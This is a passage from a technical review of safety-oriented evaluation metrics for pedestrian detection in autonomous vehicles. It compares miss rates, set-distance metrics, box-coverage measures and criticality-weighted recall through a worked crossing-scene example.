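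They also list the published scores of ten detectors from 2018 to 2022, which range from 11.0% down to 8.7% on the reasonable subset. On people with less than 65% of their box visible, the nine detectors with a published score range from 53.3% down to 32.6%. APD and F2DNet are only a tenth of a percentage point apart on the reasonable subset (8.8% and 8.7%) but 14 points apart on the heavily occluded people. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports the same gap between visible and hidden people. Its detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians in KITTI and 27% of largely occluded ones. If one pedestrian in ten were largely occluded, the overall miss rate would be 5.4%, and the largely occluded pedestrians would account for half of the misses.

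An average can also hide progress. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which describes a detector for crowded scenes, reports that its gains on CityPersons come mostly from partly hidden people, but the evidence is a set of example images, which is suggestive at best. Orientation matters as well as visibility. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested detectors trained on CityPersons and found higher miss rates for people seen from the side than for people facing towards or away from the camera, and people crossing in front of a vehicle are normally side-on to it.

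### Eight kinds of error

Feifel and colleagues tried to make the average more informative by sorting missed people into five categories and false positives into three before counting them. The images in CityPersons come from Cityscapes, whose annotators labelled each pixel with a class and, for people, the individual it belongs to. The researchers could therefore calculate how much of each box the person fills and what covers the rest. They checked for occlusion if the person filled less than 60% of the box.

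| Category | What it contains | Labelled people in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | clearly visible people whose box is at least 190 pixels high | 348 |
| Background | clearly visible people with a smaller box | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | people hidden by objects such as cars, signs and plants, or cut off by the edge of the image | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | people hidden by other people | 438 |
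| Ambiguous occlusion | people hidden by both | 130 |
| Scale error | false positives centred on a person but of the wrong size | |
| Localisation error | other false positives that overlap a person with an IoU of at least 0.25 | |
| Ghost detection | all remaining false positives | |

The limit of 190 pixels comes from a braking calculation. A vehicle travelling at speed v needs roughly

d = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + v·t

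to stop. The 2 m are a safety margin, and the 4 m are the distance from the vehicle's rear axle to its front. The friction coefficient μ is 0.3, which is a cautious value, g is 9.81 m/s², and the processing time t is 0.4 seconds. At 30 km/h, with the last two terms rounded up to whole metres, this gives 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 m. A person 1.7 m tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high in a Cityscapes image.

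The filtered log-average miss rate is the log-average miss rate (LAMR) for one category of people. A second version counts ghost detections per image instead of false positives per image, so it does not count scale and localisation errors.

For the crossing scene, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 27 m at 10 m/s. If all five people are clearly visible, P1 and P2 are in the foreground and the other three are in the background. Y misses all three people in the background, while X detects them all. In the foreground, X misses one of the two people and Y misses neither, so the miss rate is 50% for X and zero for Y. The foreground miss rate therefore ranks Y above X, which is the reverse of the AP ranking.

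To see whether this happens with real networks, Feifel and colleagues trained 44 of them on CityPersons. They used four designs and trained each one eleven times from different random starting values. The table shows each design's average score in percent, where lower is better.

| Design | LAMR, reasonable subset | Foreground | Background | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
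| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 1.6 |

The standard score ranks the four designs in the same order as the background score. This is unsurprising, since clearly visible people in the background outnumber those in the foreground by more than three to one. The foreground order is different. FPN-ResNet-50, which is last on the standard score, comes second, and MDLA-UP-34, which is second on the standard score, comes last when only ghosts count as false positives.

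However, the differences in the foreground are small. With 348 people, the gap between 3.8% and 4.5% is two or three people, and the 95% confidence intervals of those two designs overlap. BGC-HRNet-w32 also comes first in every column, so an engineer who chose by the standard score would have chosen well here. The study gives stronger evidence that the standard score mostly measures performance on distant people than it does for any particular ranking of the designs on near ones.

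The study's most useful result for a deployed system comes from finding, for each network, the highest confidence threshold at which it missed as few foreground people as it ever would. Seven of the 44 networks each missed one of the 348 foreground people (0.29%) even at a threshold of 0.01. The network with the fewest ghosts at its threshold still produced 0.48 per image, or nearly five a second for a camera that takes ten images a second. It was an FPN-ResNet-50, the design with the worst standard score. Neither the standard nor the filtered averages predicted the number of ghosts at these thresholds. The required threshold also varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so engineers would have to determine it separately for every trained network.

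The categories also have weaknesses. "Foreground" depends on the height of the box, not the vehicle's path, so a person behind a railing ten metres away counts as much as one in the lane. It also excludes anyone who is mostly hidden, however near, so a child emerging from behind a parked van eight metres ahead would fall under environmental occlusion. The minimum height of 190 pixels applies to a speed of 30 km/h. At 50 km/h the same formula gives a distance of 45 m, so the minimum would be about half as many pixels.

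### Distances between sets

Engineers who track aircraft by radar had to score partly right lists long before pedestrian detection used neural networks. A tracker reports a set of positions, which may be larger or smaller than the set of true positions. Schuhmacher, Vo and Vo (2008), in *A Consistent Metric for Performance Evaluation of Multi-Object Filters*, illustrate the difficulty of judging which report is closest to the truth with an example of two real targets and three reports. The first report has two points, both close to the targets. The second has a single point that almost coincides with one target. The third has two nearly perfect points and an extra one where there is no target.

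One proposed requirement is that the score be a metric in the mathematical sense. The distance between two sets must be zero only if the sets are identical, be the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, so that going from A to C via B is never shorter than going directly. The triangle inequality limits the effect of unreliable labels. If the labels are within some distance ε of the true positions, the score of any report against the labels differs by at most ε from its score against the truth. *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?* (2020) criticises mAP and the log-average miss rate for not accounting for such requirements, and examines replacements from the theory of point patterns.

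The optimal sub-pattern assignment metric (OSPA) of Schuhmacher and colleagues comes from that theory. It pairs each point of the smaller set with a different point of the larger one to minimise the total distance. Each pair adds the distance between its points, up to a maximum of c, and each leftover point adds c. (From here on, c is a distance in metres, no longer a confidence threshold.) OSPA is the sum divided by the number of points in the larger set. In the paper's example, c is 200 m, the points in each of seven pairs are 90 m apart, and three points are left over, so OSPA is (7 × 90 + 3 × 200)/10 = 123 m. An exponent p can give large errors more weight, and the example uses p = 1.

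The cut-off c sets how heavily the score penalizes a wrong count relative to a wrong position. In 1,000 simulated runs with two tracking methods, the average errors were about 11 and 12 m per target with c = 30 m, and about 20 and 26 m with c = 100 m. With c = 2,828 m, the diagonal of the observed area, they were about 300 and 500 m. The same method had the lower average error each time, but whether its lead looked trivial or large depended on c.

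Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, found two faults in OSPA. If there are no real targets, it gives a distance of c whether the tracker reports one phantom or a hundred, because it divides by the number of points. It also penalizes misses and phantoms only through the difference in size between the two sets, so a phantom can offset a miss. If a tracker finds only one of two targets, adding a phantom far from both leaves its OSPA distance unchanged, since the two sets now have the same size.

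Their generalised metric, GOSPA, drops the division and charges for each unpaired point separately. For a set G of real people and a set D of reported ones,

GOSPA(G, D) = [ min over γ of ( Σ d(x, y)^p + (c^p/2) · (|G| − |γ|) + (c^p/2) · (|D| − |γ|) ) ]^(1/p)

where γ is a choice of pairs, each joining one person x in G with one report y in D, |γ| is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over those pairs. The three terms are the location error, the cost of missed people and the cost of phantoms.

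The factor of ½ makes these penalties consistent. If the metric leaves a missed person and an unrelated phantom unpaired, their combined penalty is c^p, which is also the most OSPA would add for pairing them. Other factors lead to odd results. In a simulation with two targets, three phantoms and c = 8, the score without the ½ improved from 28.5 to 24 when the tracker went from finding both targets to finding neither, while GOSPA worsened from 16.5 to 20. *Non-Myopic Sensor Control for Target Search and Track* (2023), which uses GOSPA to decide where sensors should look next, keeps the factor at ½ because no other value lets the metric split into these three penalties.

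For the crossing scene, assume exact positions and p = 1. X has no location error, no phantoms and one missed person, so its distance from the truth is c/2. Y misses three people, so its distance is 3c/2. X is closer to the truth for any value of c and any finite p. GOSPA meets every mathematical requirement for a distance between sets, but it gives the better score to X, the detector that misses the person in the lane.

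This is partly because a metric must give the same distance in both directions. Missing a person must therefore receive the same penalty as reporting a person in the same place when the street is empty, although a miss can kill someone and a phantom usually causes unnecessary braking. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting the three terms separately and judging each by its own standard.

GOSPA has no sudden IoU-style cut-off, because the penalty for a pair grows steadily until the points are c apart. That is an advantage over AP, but GOSPA can penalize a poorly placed box more than a missed object. With c = 2 m and p = 1, missing a person adds a penalty of 1 m, whereas reporting them 1.2 m from their true position adds 1.2 m. For a vehicle approaching that person, a report in slightly the wrong place is usually much better than none.

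### The localisation-recall-precision error

Oksuz and colleagues brought the idea of combining the three kinds of error from target tracking to image detection. Their localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error works with boxes and IoU:

LRP = [ Σ (1 − IoU_i)/(1 − τ) + FP + FN ] / (TP + FP + FN)

The sum is over the matched boxes, and τ is the matching threshold, normally 0.5. A perfect match has an error of 0, a match with an IoU of 0.75 has an error of 0.5, and a match that barely meets the threshold has an error of almost 1, nearly as much as a missed person. The total lies between 0 and 1. Its three components are the average location error of the matches, one minus precision, and one minus recall.

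The components of the LRP error distinguish outputs that AP cannot. Of the three outputs with equal AP, the one with phantoms and the one with misses both have a total LRP error of 0.5. The output with phantoms has a false positive component of 0.5 and a miss component of zero, and the output with misses has the reverse. An evaluator who publishes only the total loses this distinction.

Oksuz and colleagues describe LRP as continuous, meaning that a tiny shift of a box never makes the score jump. This is true for an image with one object, but under their formula the score can jump when there are several. If four boxes fit perfectly and a fifth has an IoU just above 0.5, the error is 1/5 = 0.20. If the fifth box's IoU drops just below 0.5, the box counts as both a false positive and a miss, and the error becomes 2/6 = 0.33.

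LRP applies to a single confidence threshold, which is what a deployed detector has. To compare detectors whose thresholds haven't been set, Oksuz and colleagues take the lowest LRP error over all thresholds and recommend the threshold where it occurs. For the list of six boxes at the start of this section, if every match fits perfectly, the error is 0.50 at a threshold of 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.43 at 0.30, where the detector finds four people and reports two phantoms. In their experiments the best threshold differed from class to class, so a value that suits cars may be wrong for pedestrians. The recommended threshold gives the best balance when a phantom and a miss count equally, but a vehicle may need a lower one to miss fewer objects.

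In the crossing scene with exact boxes, LRP is 0.2 for X and 0.6 for Y. An evaluator can use the formula to weight misses more heavily than phantoms, which seems the obvious adjustment for safety. This weighting would only increase X's lead here, because Y has three misses and X has one.

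## How much of a person must the box cover?

A planner steers the vehicle through space that has no box in it. If a detector finds a person but places the box too far to one side, the planner treats part of the space they occupy as free, and the vehicle can hit them. Intersection over union (IoU) does not measure how much of the person is outside the box. It penalizes boxes that are too large as well as those that are too small, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a box twice the true size scores the same as one half the true size.

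Their two example boxes both have an IoU of about 0.5 with the label. One is 41% too large in both dimensions and can surround the whole person. The other is displaced by 18% in both dimensions, so it covers only 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the label. If the label is 60 cm wide and 1.7 m high, the displaced box leaves out a strip 11 cm wide along one side and another 31 cm high at the top or bottom. A vehicle that steers just clear of the larger box misses the person, but it may hit them if it steers just clear of the displaced box.

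### Coverage and containment

A simple alternative is to divide the overlap by the area of the label alone. This is intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the share of the true box that the predicted box covers:

IoGT = area(B ∩ G) / area(G)

where B is the predicted box and G the labelled one. It reaches 1 when the predicted box contains the whole label.

| Predicted box | IoU | IoGT |
|---|---|---|
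| 41% too large in both dimensions, surrounding the label | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Right size, displaced by 18% in both dimensions | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Half the area, inside the label | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three times too large in both dimensions, surrounding the label | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, go further and define a pedestrian detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box. (Taken literally, "strictly" would rule out a perfect match, but they evidently mean that no part of the labelled box may stick out.) They assume a planner that adds no safety margin of its own and never drives into a box. With such a planner, the vehicle stays away from a person who is entirely inside the predicted box, even if the IoU is below 0.5. It could still hit an arm that is outside the box, even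 if the IoU is above 0.5.

The definition depends on that assumption about the planner. Most planners keep some distance from every box, so a box that cuts off a few centimetres of elbow is harmless. Yet it fails strict containment, just as a box that misses half the body does. IoGT distinguishes the two, but it doesn't measure which side of the person is exposed. If the box on P2, who stands at the kerb in the crossing scene, is 20 cm too far from the road, the vehicle leaves too little room. If the box is 20 cm too close to the road, the vehicle leaves more room than it needs. IoU and IoGT are the same in both cases.

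### Coverage as seen from the vehicle

Containment in the image also does not show that the predicted distance is right. A detector that outputs cuboids could place a very large pedestrian 30 m away when the real one is 12 m away, and the predicted outline would still surround the real person in the camera's view. In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) therefore propose a metric, Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), that requires the predicted cuboid to cover the true one as seen from above as well as from the vehicle.

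For the view from the vehicle, the evaluator projects the eight corners of each cuboid onto an image plane and draws the smallest upright rectangle around them. The predicted rectangle must contain the true one. For the view from above, the nearest point of the predicted box must be no farther from the vehicle than the nearest point of the true box. The sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle must also not cross, because a predicted box at the wrong angle can have a nearer corner and still leave part of the object exposed.

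A prediction either meets these conditions or fails them, and USC also has a graded score. It multiplies the IoGT of the two rectangles by an average distance ratio:

USC = IoGT × ( Π_i d_G(i) / max(d_P(i), d_G(i)) )^(1/3)

Here i runs over three points of each box: the nearest point and the leftmost and rightmost corners as seen from the vehicle. Their distances from the vehicle are d_G for the true box and d_P for the predicted box. If all three points of a person's true box are 12 m away and the detector places them half a metre too far, the ratio is 12/12.5 = 0.96. At 3 m, the same error gives 3/3.5 = 0.86. Placing the person too near is not penalised.

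Liao and colleagues scored four detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. For objects within 10 m, the camera-based detector PGD had a higher mean average precision than FCOS3D, another camera-based detector, but a lower average USC score. The gap between camera and lidar detectors was also much smaller on USC than on average precision. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that camera detectors cover nearby objects better than their accuracy suggests. But the gap may also be smaller because the USC average includes only objects that the detector found, so a camera detector is not penalized for objects it missed.

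### Giving the near side more weight

Once a box meets both USC conditions, its score is 1 and cannot improve, as Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, acknowledge. A box that just covers a person and one that fills the whole lane in front of them can score the same. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, offer a measure that keeps distinguishing between such boxes. Ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU) works from above and gives each point of the true box a weight

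ω(x, y) = [ρ(centre) / ρ(x, y)]^α

where ρ is the distance from the vehicle and α sets how strongly the weight depends on it. The centre of the object always has a weight of 1, nearer points have more and farther points less. With W(·) for an area weighted in this way,

EC-IoU = W(B ∩ G) / [ W(G) + area(B) − area(B ∩ G) ]

The last two terms measure the part of the predicted box that lies outside the true one. They keep oversized boxes from scoring well, and only a box that matches the true one exactly scores 1.

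The weighting affects scores considerably for trucks but very little for pedestrians. If a truck is 10 m long and centred 12 m ahead, a predicted box of the right size that is a sixth of the truck's length too near or too far has an IoU of 0.71 either way. With α = 1, its EC-IoU is 0.76 if it is too near, covering the truck's rear end, and 0.66 if it is too far. For a person 60 cm deep at the same distance, the corresponding scores are 0.717 and 0.711, because no part of a person is much nearer to the vehicle than any other. A larger α widens the gap, but at ordinary settings EC-IoU has nearly the same faults as IoU for pedestrians.

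Measuring error along and across the vehicle's direction of travel would suit them better. Liao and colleagues describe one such measure, the support distance error, which compares the predicted and true edges in each direction. It would show which way the box on P2 was displaced.

### Making every box larger

If a safe box is one that contains the person, developers can make detections safer without retraining the network by enlarging every box before it reaches the planner. Cheng and colleagues use the training images to measure how much wider and taller each predicted box that does not cover its label would have to be to cover it, with its centre fixed. They then take the largest width and height factors. In their illustration, three boxes need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times as high, so the software makes every later box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times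 as high.

They wrote out the argument for this remedy in formal logic and checked it with a theorem prover. It needs four premises:

1. What is true of the detector's output on the training images is also true on every image in the conditions the system is designed for.
2. In the training images, every label lies inside an enlarged box.
3. In the training images, every person lies inside their label.
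4. If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The conclusion is that, on the road, the enlarged boxes cover the people. The first draft of the argument had only premises 1 and 2, and the theorem prover showed that the conclusion did not follow from them. Given full confidence in those two premises, some methods of combining evidence in safety cases would still have assigned the conclusion 100% confidence. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat such confidence figures as upper bounds.

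They call their version of premise 1 extremely strong, and it is hard to believe as stated. Networks usually fit their training images better than new ones, so factors measured on training images are probably too small.

Premise 3 depends on how annotators draw the boxes. Under the labelling rules of *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, they draw the tightest box that contains all of a person's pixels. If something hides part of the person, they estimate the rest from cues such as expected size, shadows and neighbouring frames, so the label is partly a guess for the people who are hardest for detectors to locate. According to the rules, the box of someone walking side-on grows and shrinks with each stride, so a box that fitted a moment ago may no longer contain the leading foot.

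Premise 2 fails if the detector misses anyone, because then there is no box to enlarge. In the crossing scene, no enlargement factor would make X's output safe for P1.

### The worst case for a given overlap

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, derive the factor from geometry instead of measuring it. They assume that every box has an IoU of at least α with its label (α is now an overlap, no longer the exponent in EC-IoU). The smallest factor that then guarantees containment is

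k = (2 − α) / α

The worst case is a predicted box inside the label that has the same height and touches one side, but is only α times as wide. If the label is 60 cm wide and α is 0.5, the box might cover only the left 30 cm. Because the box grows equally in both directions, it must gain 30 cm on each side to reach the person's right edge, which makes it 90 cm wide, three times its original width.

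No other arrangement needs a larger factor. The overlap contains at least a share α of the label's area, so its width and height are each at least α times the label's. Conversely, if a vehicle can tolerate a factor of k, its detector needs an IoU of at least 2/(1 + k). For example, a factor of 1.5 requires an IoU of at least 0.8.

To see how often the worst case comes up, Schuster and colleagues measured the factors that YOLOv5s, a small detector, needed for the width of cars in simulated street scenes.

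| IoU at least | Factor that always suffices | Largest measured | Average measured | Average plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.67 | 2.36 | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Most boxes needed almost no enlargement, but a few needed a great deal. Among boxes with an IoU of 0.5 or more, the largest measured factor was about ten standard deviations above the average, so even a margin of six standard deviations would have been too small for that car. Schuster and colleagues note that, without more knowledge of the distribution, such a margin guarantees only that fewer than 2.8% of boxes exceed it. The images contained no pedestrians, whose outlines change as they walk, so the measurements are of little use for estimating the factor people would need.

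The paper presents the geometric factor as free of the assumption that new images resemble the training images. The formula itself doesn't need that assumption, but it starts from the condition that every box reaches an IoU of 0.5. A vehicle on the road has no labels, so it cannot calculate the IoU of its boxes. Evidence for the condition has to come from tests, and it applies on the road only if the tests resemble the road. Statistical methods replace "every box" with a stated share of boxes, which is easier to support.

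### Counting the planner's own margin

If the planner already keeps a fixed distance b from each side of every box, the enlargement can be smaller. Schuster and colleagues give the remaining factor as

k_res = max(k − 2b/W, 1)

where W is the greatest width an object of that class can have in view. For cars this hardly helps. The largest car that German law allows measures 7.43 m from corner to corner, so a distance of 50 cm reduces the factor from 3 only to 2.87.

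For pedestrians it helps much more. At an IoU of 0.5 or more, the box covers at least half the label's width. If no pedestrian's label is wider than 1 m, at most 50 cm is exposed, so a planner that stays 50 cm away from every box already clears the person's full width, though with no extra margin. The formula would still give a factor of 2, because it combines the widest possible box with the worst possible fit, and the two cannot occur together for a person at most 1 m wide.

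This is a reason to set requirements in metres. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, requires the detector to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position at distances of up to 80 m. Engineers can compare this limit directly with the distance the planner keeps from pedestrians. But the limit treats all directions alike. At 80 m, an error of 50 cm along the road hardly matters, while the same error across the road can make a pedestrian in the lane appear to be on the kerb.

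### The objection from oversized boxes

A detector could satisfy any pure coverage rule by reporting a single box that fills the image, but the vehicle would then never move. Enlarging boxes causes a milder form of this problem. A factor of 3 turns a perfect box 60 cm wide into one 1.8 m wide, which extends 60 cm beyond the person on each side. If P2 stands 50 cm from the edge of the vehicle's lane, her enlarged box reaches into the lane, and the vehicle brakes for someone who is waiting on the pavement, which drivers behind may not expect.

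An evaluator can also limit the size of the box. When a box contains the label, the overlap is the label itself, so IoU equals the label's area divided by the box's area. Requiring both containment and an IoU of at least 0.5 therefore allows boxes with up to twice the label's area. Enlarging a box by the factors of 1.9 and 1.2 in Cheng and colleagues' illustration multiplies its area by 2.28, so a box that fitted perfectly would drop to an IoU of 0.44. The usual matching rule would then count the box as a phantom and the person as missed. Evaluators who score enlarged boxes need a limit that allows for the enlargement.

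The other reply is to average USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), as Liao and colleagues do. Half of NDS comes from average precision and half from five errors, including one for size. They report that the combined score tracked collisions in simulation better than either part. But it only weakly discourages oversized boxes. The size error makes up a tenth of NDS and so a twentieth of the combined score, and average precision on nuScenes depends on the distance between box centres, which enlargement does not change. Enlarging every box could therefore lower a detector's combined score by at most 0.05. PGD, with an average USC of 0.75, could raise its combined score by up to 0.12 through better coverage.

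Training needs a similar restraint, because a network trained only to maximize IoGT could enlarge its boxes without penalty. Liao and colleagues therefore gave coverage 20% of the weight and a standard accuracy measure the other 80%. PGD's average USC over all classes rose from 75.4% to 78.5%, with no loss in NDS. For pedestrians, it rose only from 72.8% to 73.2%, compared with 72.9% after further training on accuracy alone.

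### When a loose box is good enough

All these rules are meant for vehicles that have to stop for people or steer around them. Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026), in *ROD-Dataset*, consider a device that warns pedestrians who have impaired vision, or who are looking at their phones, about obstacles such as stairs, benches and manholes. They argue that an imprecise box is a success because the user needs to know that something is there, whereas the user may walk into an obstacle that has no box. A false alarm causes an unnecessary vibration or spoken warning. They therefore rank detectors by recall rather than by average precision over strict IoU thresholds, which penalizes loosely placed boxes.

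Zandi and colleagues trained six small detectors on images from their collection of 24,326 and tested them on 1,629 held-out images from the same collection. YOLOv9t had the highest mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5 (0.882), with a recall of 0.880. YOLO12n ranked third on mean average precision (0.878) but had the highest recall (0.889).

The evidence is weaker than the argument. These recall figures are averages over 25 classes, and about four fifths of YOLO12n's lead over YOLOv9t comes from the class "road", which has only 37 examples in the test and isn't really an obstacle. The difference on people is more meaningful. YOLO12n had a recall of 0.859 and YOLOv9t had 0.819, which means YOLO12n found about 13 more of the 320 people in the test. Recall also requires a minimum overlap between box and label, so a loose box on a real bench can count as a miss, although by the paper's argument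 it should count as a success. A measure fully consistent with that argument would accept any box that triggers the right warning in time.

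## Which missed people matter most?

Box-coverage rules apply only to people the detector has found, so they have nothing to measure when X misses P1, the person in the vehicle's lane. To make that miss cost more than a miss on the far pavement, an evaluator can give each labelled person i a weight w_i that reflects how dangerous it would be to miss them. Researchers call this danger criticality. Recall then becomes

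weighted recall = (Σ w_i over the people found) / (Σ w_i over all labelled people)

With equal weights, this weighted score is ordinary recall. Suppose the evaluator gives P1 a weight of 0.70, P2 a weight of 0.15, and P3, P4 and P5 0.05 each. X finds everyone except P1 and scores 0.30. Y finds only P1 and P2 and scores 0.85. Under ordinary recall, X would score higher, 0.8 to 0.4.

These weights are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend on their exact values. Both detectors find P2, so Y ranks higher whenever the weight assigned to P1 exceeds the total assigned to P3, P4 and P5.

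### Distance and time to collision

Distance is the simplest stand-in for danger. *From Evaluation to Verification* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2021) tested a network that assigns a class to every pixel, using pedestrians placed 2 to 120 m from a vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. The paper measured the IoU between each person's predicted and true pixels. For 1,196 pedestrians in 486 images, IoU fell roughly linearly with distance, so the average IoU depends heavily on how many distant people the test contains.

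Their metric uses no weights. It is the greatest distance within which every pedestrian reaches a required IoU, δ:

range(δ) = max { d : IoU(p) ≥ δ for every pedestrian p within distance d }

The network's range was 33 m for an IoU of 0.5 and 54 m for an IoU of 0.15. Feifel and colleagues' stopping formula gives a required distance of 27 m at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 45 m at 50 km/h, so a range of 33 m would be enough only at the lower speed. In the crossing scene, X's range ends at 12 m, where it misses P1, while Y's extends past 40 m.

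The range depends on the single worst pedestrian, so one bad label can determine it. Lyssenko and colleagues traced an outlier at about 52 m, where the network had not missed anyone, to their own software, which had drawn one box around two people standing far apart. Adding pedestrians to a test can shrink the range but never increase it, so a range measured on 1,196 pedestrians is not comparable with one measured on 100,000.

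Distance also doesn't account for motion. Time to collision, which traffic researchers have used since the 1970s, divides the distance to an object by the speed at which the gap is closing, assuming that both keep their speed and direction. For P1 it is 12 m / 10 m/s = 1.2 s. If the two paths don't meet, it is infinite. The vehicle will pass P2 in 2.5 s, but she is standing at the kerb, so her time to collision is infinite and a weight based on it alone would be zero.

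### Distance, direction and timing in one weight

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, avoid this problem with an object criticality model that also counts near passes. Assuming constant velocities, it calculates an object's current distance d, the smallest distance r at which it and the vehicle will pass each other, and the time t until they do. Each quantity gives a score that falls from 1 to 0 as it approaches a limit chosen by the evaluator:

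κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D_max)²)

κ_r = max(0, 1 − (r/R_max)²)

κ_t = max(0, 1 − (t/T_max)²)

If the object is moving away, κ_r and κ_t are zero. The object's weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

The formula gives a high weight if any one of the scores is high. It is also the formula for the probability that at least one of three independent events occurs, although Ceccarelli and Montecchi do not claim that their scores are probabilities.

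In the crossing scene, suppose P1 is straight ahead, P2 is 2 m to the side of the vehicle's centre line, and the other three are 45 m ahead and 8 m to the side. The table gives the weights and the resulting weighted recall for two of the settings Ceccarelli and Montecchi use.

| D_max, R_max, T_max | P1 | P2 | P3, P4, P5 (each) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 20 m, 8 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
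| 25 m, 5 m, 2 s | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

With the first limits, the people on the far pavement count almost as much as P1, because 8 m is short compared with the 20 m limit. The scores are nearly the same as plain recall, and X leads. With the second limits, the people on the far pavement have no weight, and Y gets a perfect score. Either detector can therefore score higher under this model, depending on three numbers the evaluator has to choose.

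Ceccarelli and Montecchi keep misses and phantoms apart by weighting recall and precision separately. If κ is the weight calculated from the labels and κ′ the weight calculated from the detector's own estimates of position and velocity, then

safety-weighted recall = Σ_found κ′ / (Σ_found κ + Σ_missed κ)

reliability-weighted precision = Σ_found κ / (Σ_found κ′ + Σ_phantom κ′)

Both scores have a maximum of 1. "Reliability" here means driving without unnecessary interruptions, so a false detection in the vehicle's lane lowers precision more than one far from its path.

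Because recall uses κ′ in its numerator, overestimating the danger from people the detector finds can cancel out a miss. Suppose a detector misses one person with a weight of 0.9 and finds three with a weight of 0.3 each, but gives those three 0.6 each. Its safety-weighted recall is 1.8/1.8 = 1, as if it had missed nobody. Its reliability-weighted precision drops to 0.5, so the evaluator will see the error only by looking at both figures. Using the label weights throughout would remove the problem.

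Critical average precision is average precision (AP) calculated from these two measures instead of the unweighted ones. Its value depends on the limits chosen. Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculated it for nine detectors on nuScenes with 1,500 combinations of limits. The detectors' ranking differed from their AP ranking in 567 combinations when a predicted box's centre had to be within 0.5 m of the label's centre, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 m away.

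Those counts are large partly because many of the detectors were nearly tied. With the 4 m tolerance, for example, the detector REG1.6 led SSNREG by 0.889 to 0.886 on AP, while SSNREG led by 0.929 to 0.926 on critical average precision with limits of 20 m, 25 m and 4 s. A small change in weights can reverse a gap of 0.003. The experiment also covered only cars, so it doesn't show how much the weights would matter for pedestrians.

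*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier weighting schemes because a high weight doesn't indicate how hard the vehicle would have to brake. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) addresses the separate question of whether such weights also help a vehicle plan its route.

### One fatal miss among many successes

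Weighted recall adds up successes, so enough easy ones can compensate for a fatal miss. Suppose fifteen people are standing on the far pavement instead of three, each still with a weight of 0.05. Their weights add up to 0.75, more than P1's 0.70. If X finds all fifteen and Y finds none, X again scores higher, 0.56 to 0.53, although it is still about to drive into P1. In a test of thousands of images, one such miss changes the total too little to notice.

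A veto prevents this. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, first published in 2020, start with a score for detection accuracy and box overlap, then adjust it for distance and delay. They also predict the movement of each missed object for slightly longer than the vehicle needs to brake. If it comes closer than a set safety distance, they estimate the impact speed and assign a factor:

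| Expected result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| almost no effect | 0.9 |
| risk of minor injuries | 0.75 |
| risk of serious injuries | 0.5 |
| high probability of death | 0 |

The lowest factor in the frame multiplies the score. In one scene from KITTI, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no phantoms, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. One of the four objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course. The factor was 0, and so was the score. (The researchers had raised the speeds in the recording to create the collision course, so the scene demonstrates the metric and isn't a near miss that really happened.)

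A veto cannot rank two bad detectors. A detector that misses only the cyclist scores zero, the same as one that reports nothing. Developers who reduce the fatal misses in a frame from four to one would see no improvement in their score.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, look for a middle way. Their metric also covers lane detection, but its object score is

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

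where c is an object's criticality. For a missed object, w is its criticality times the severity of a collision, and for a detected object w has to be zero if the score is to measure detection. The worst miss comes first and counts sixteen times, and the second worst counts four times. (The paper describes the order as increasing, which would give the factor of 16 to the least dangerous object, so it presumably means the reverse.)

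To compare the three approaches, suppose that everyone in a scene has a criticality of 1 and that any collision would be fatal.

| People in the scene | People missed | Weighted recall | EPSM object score | Score with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

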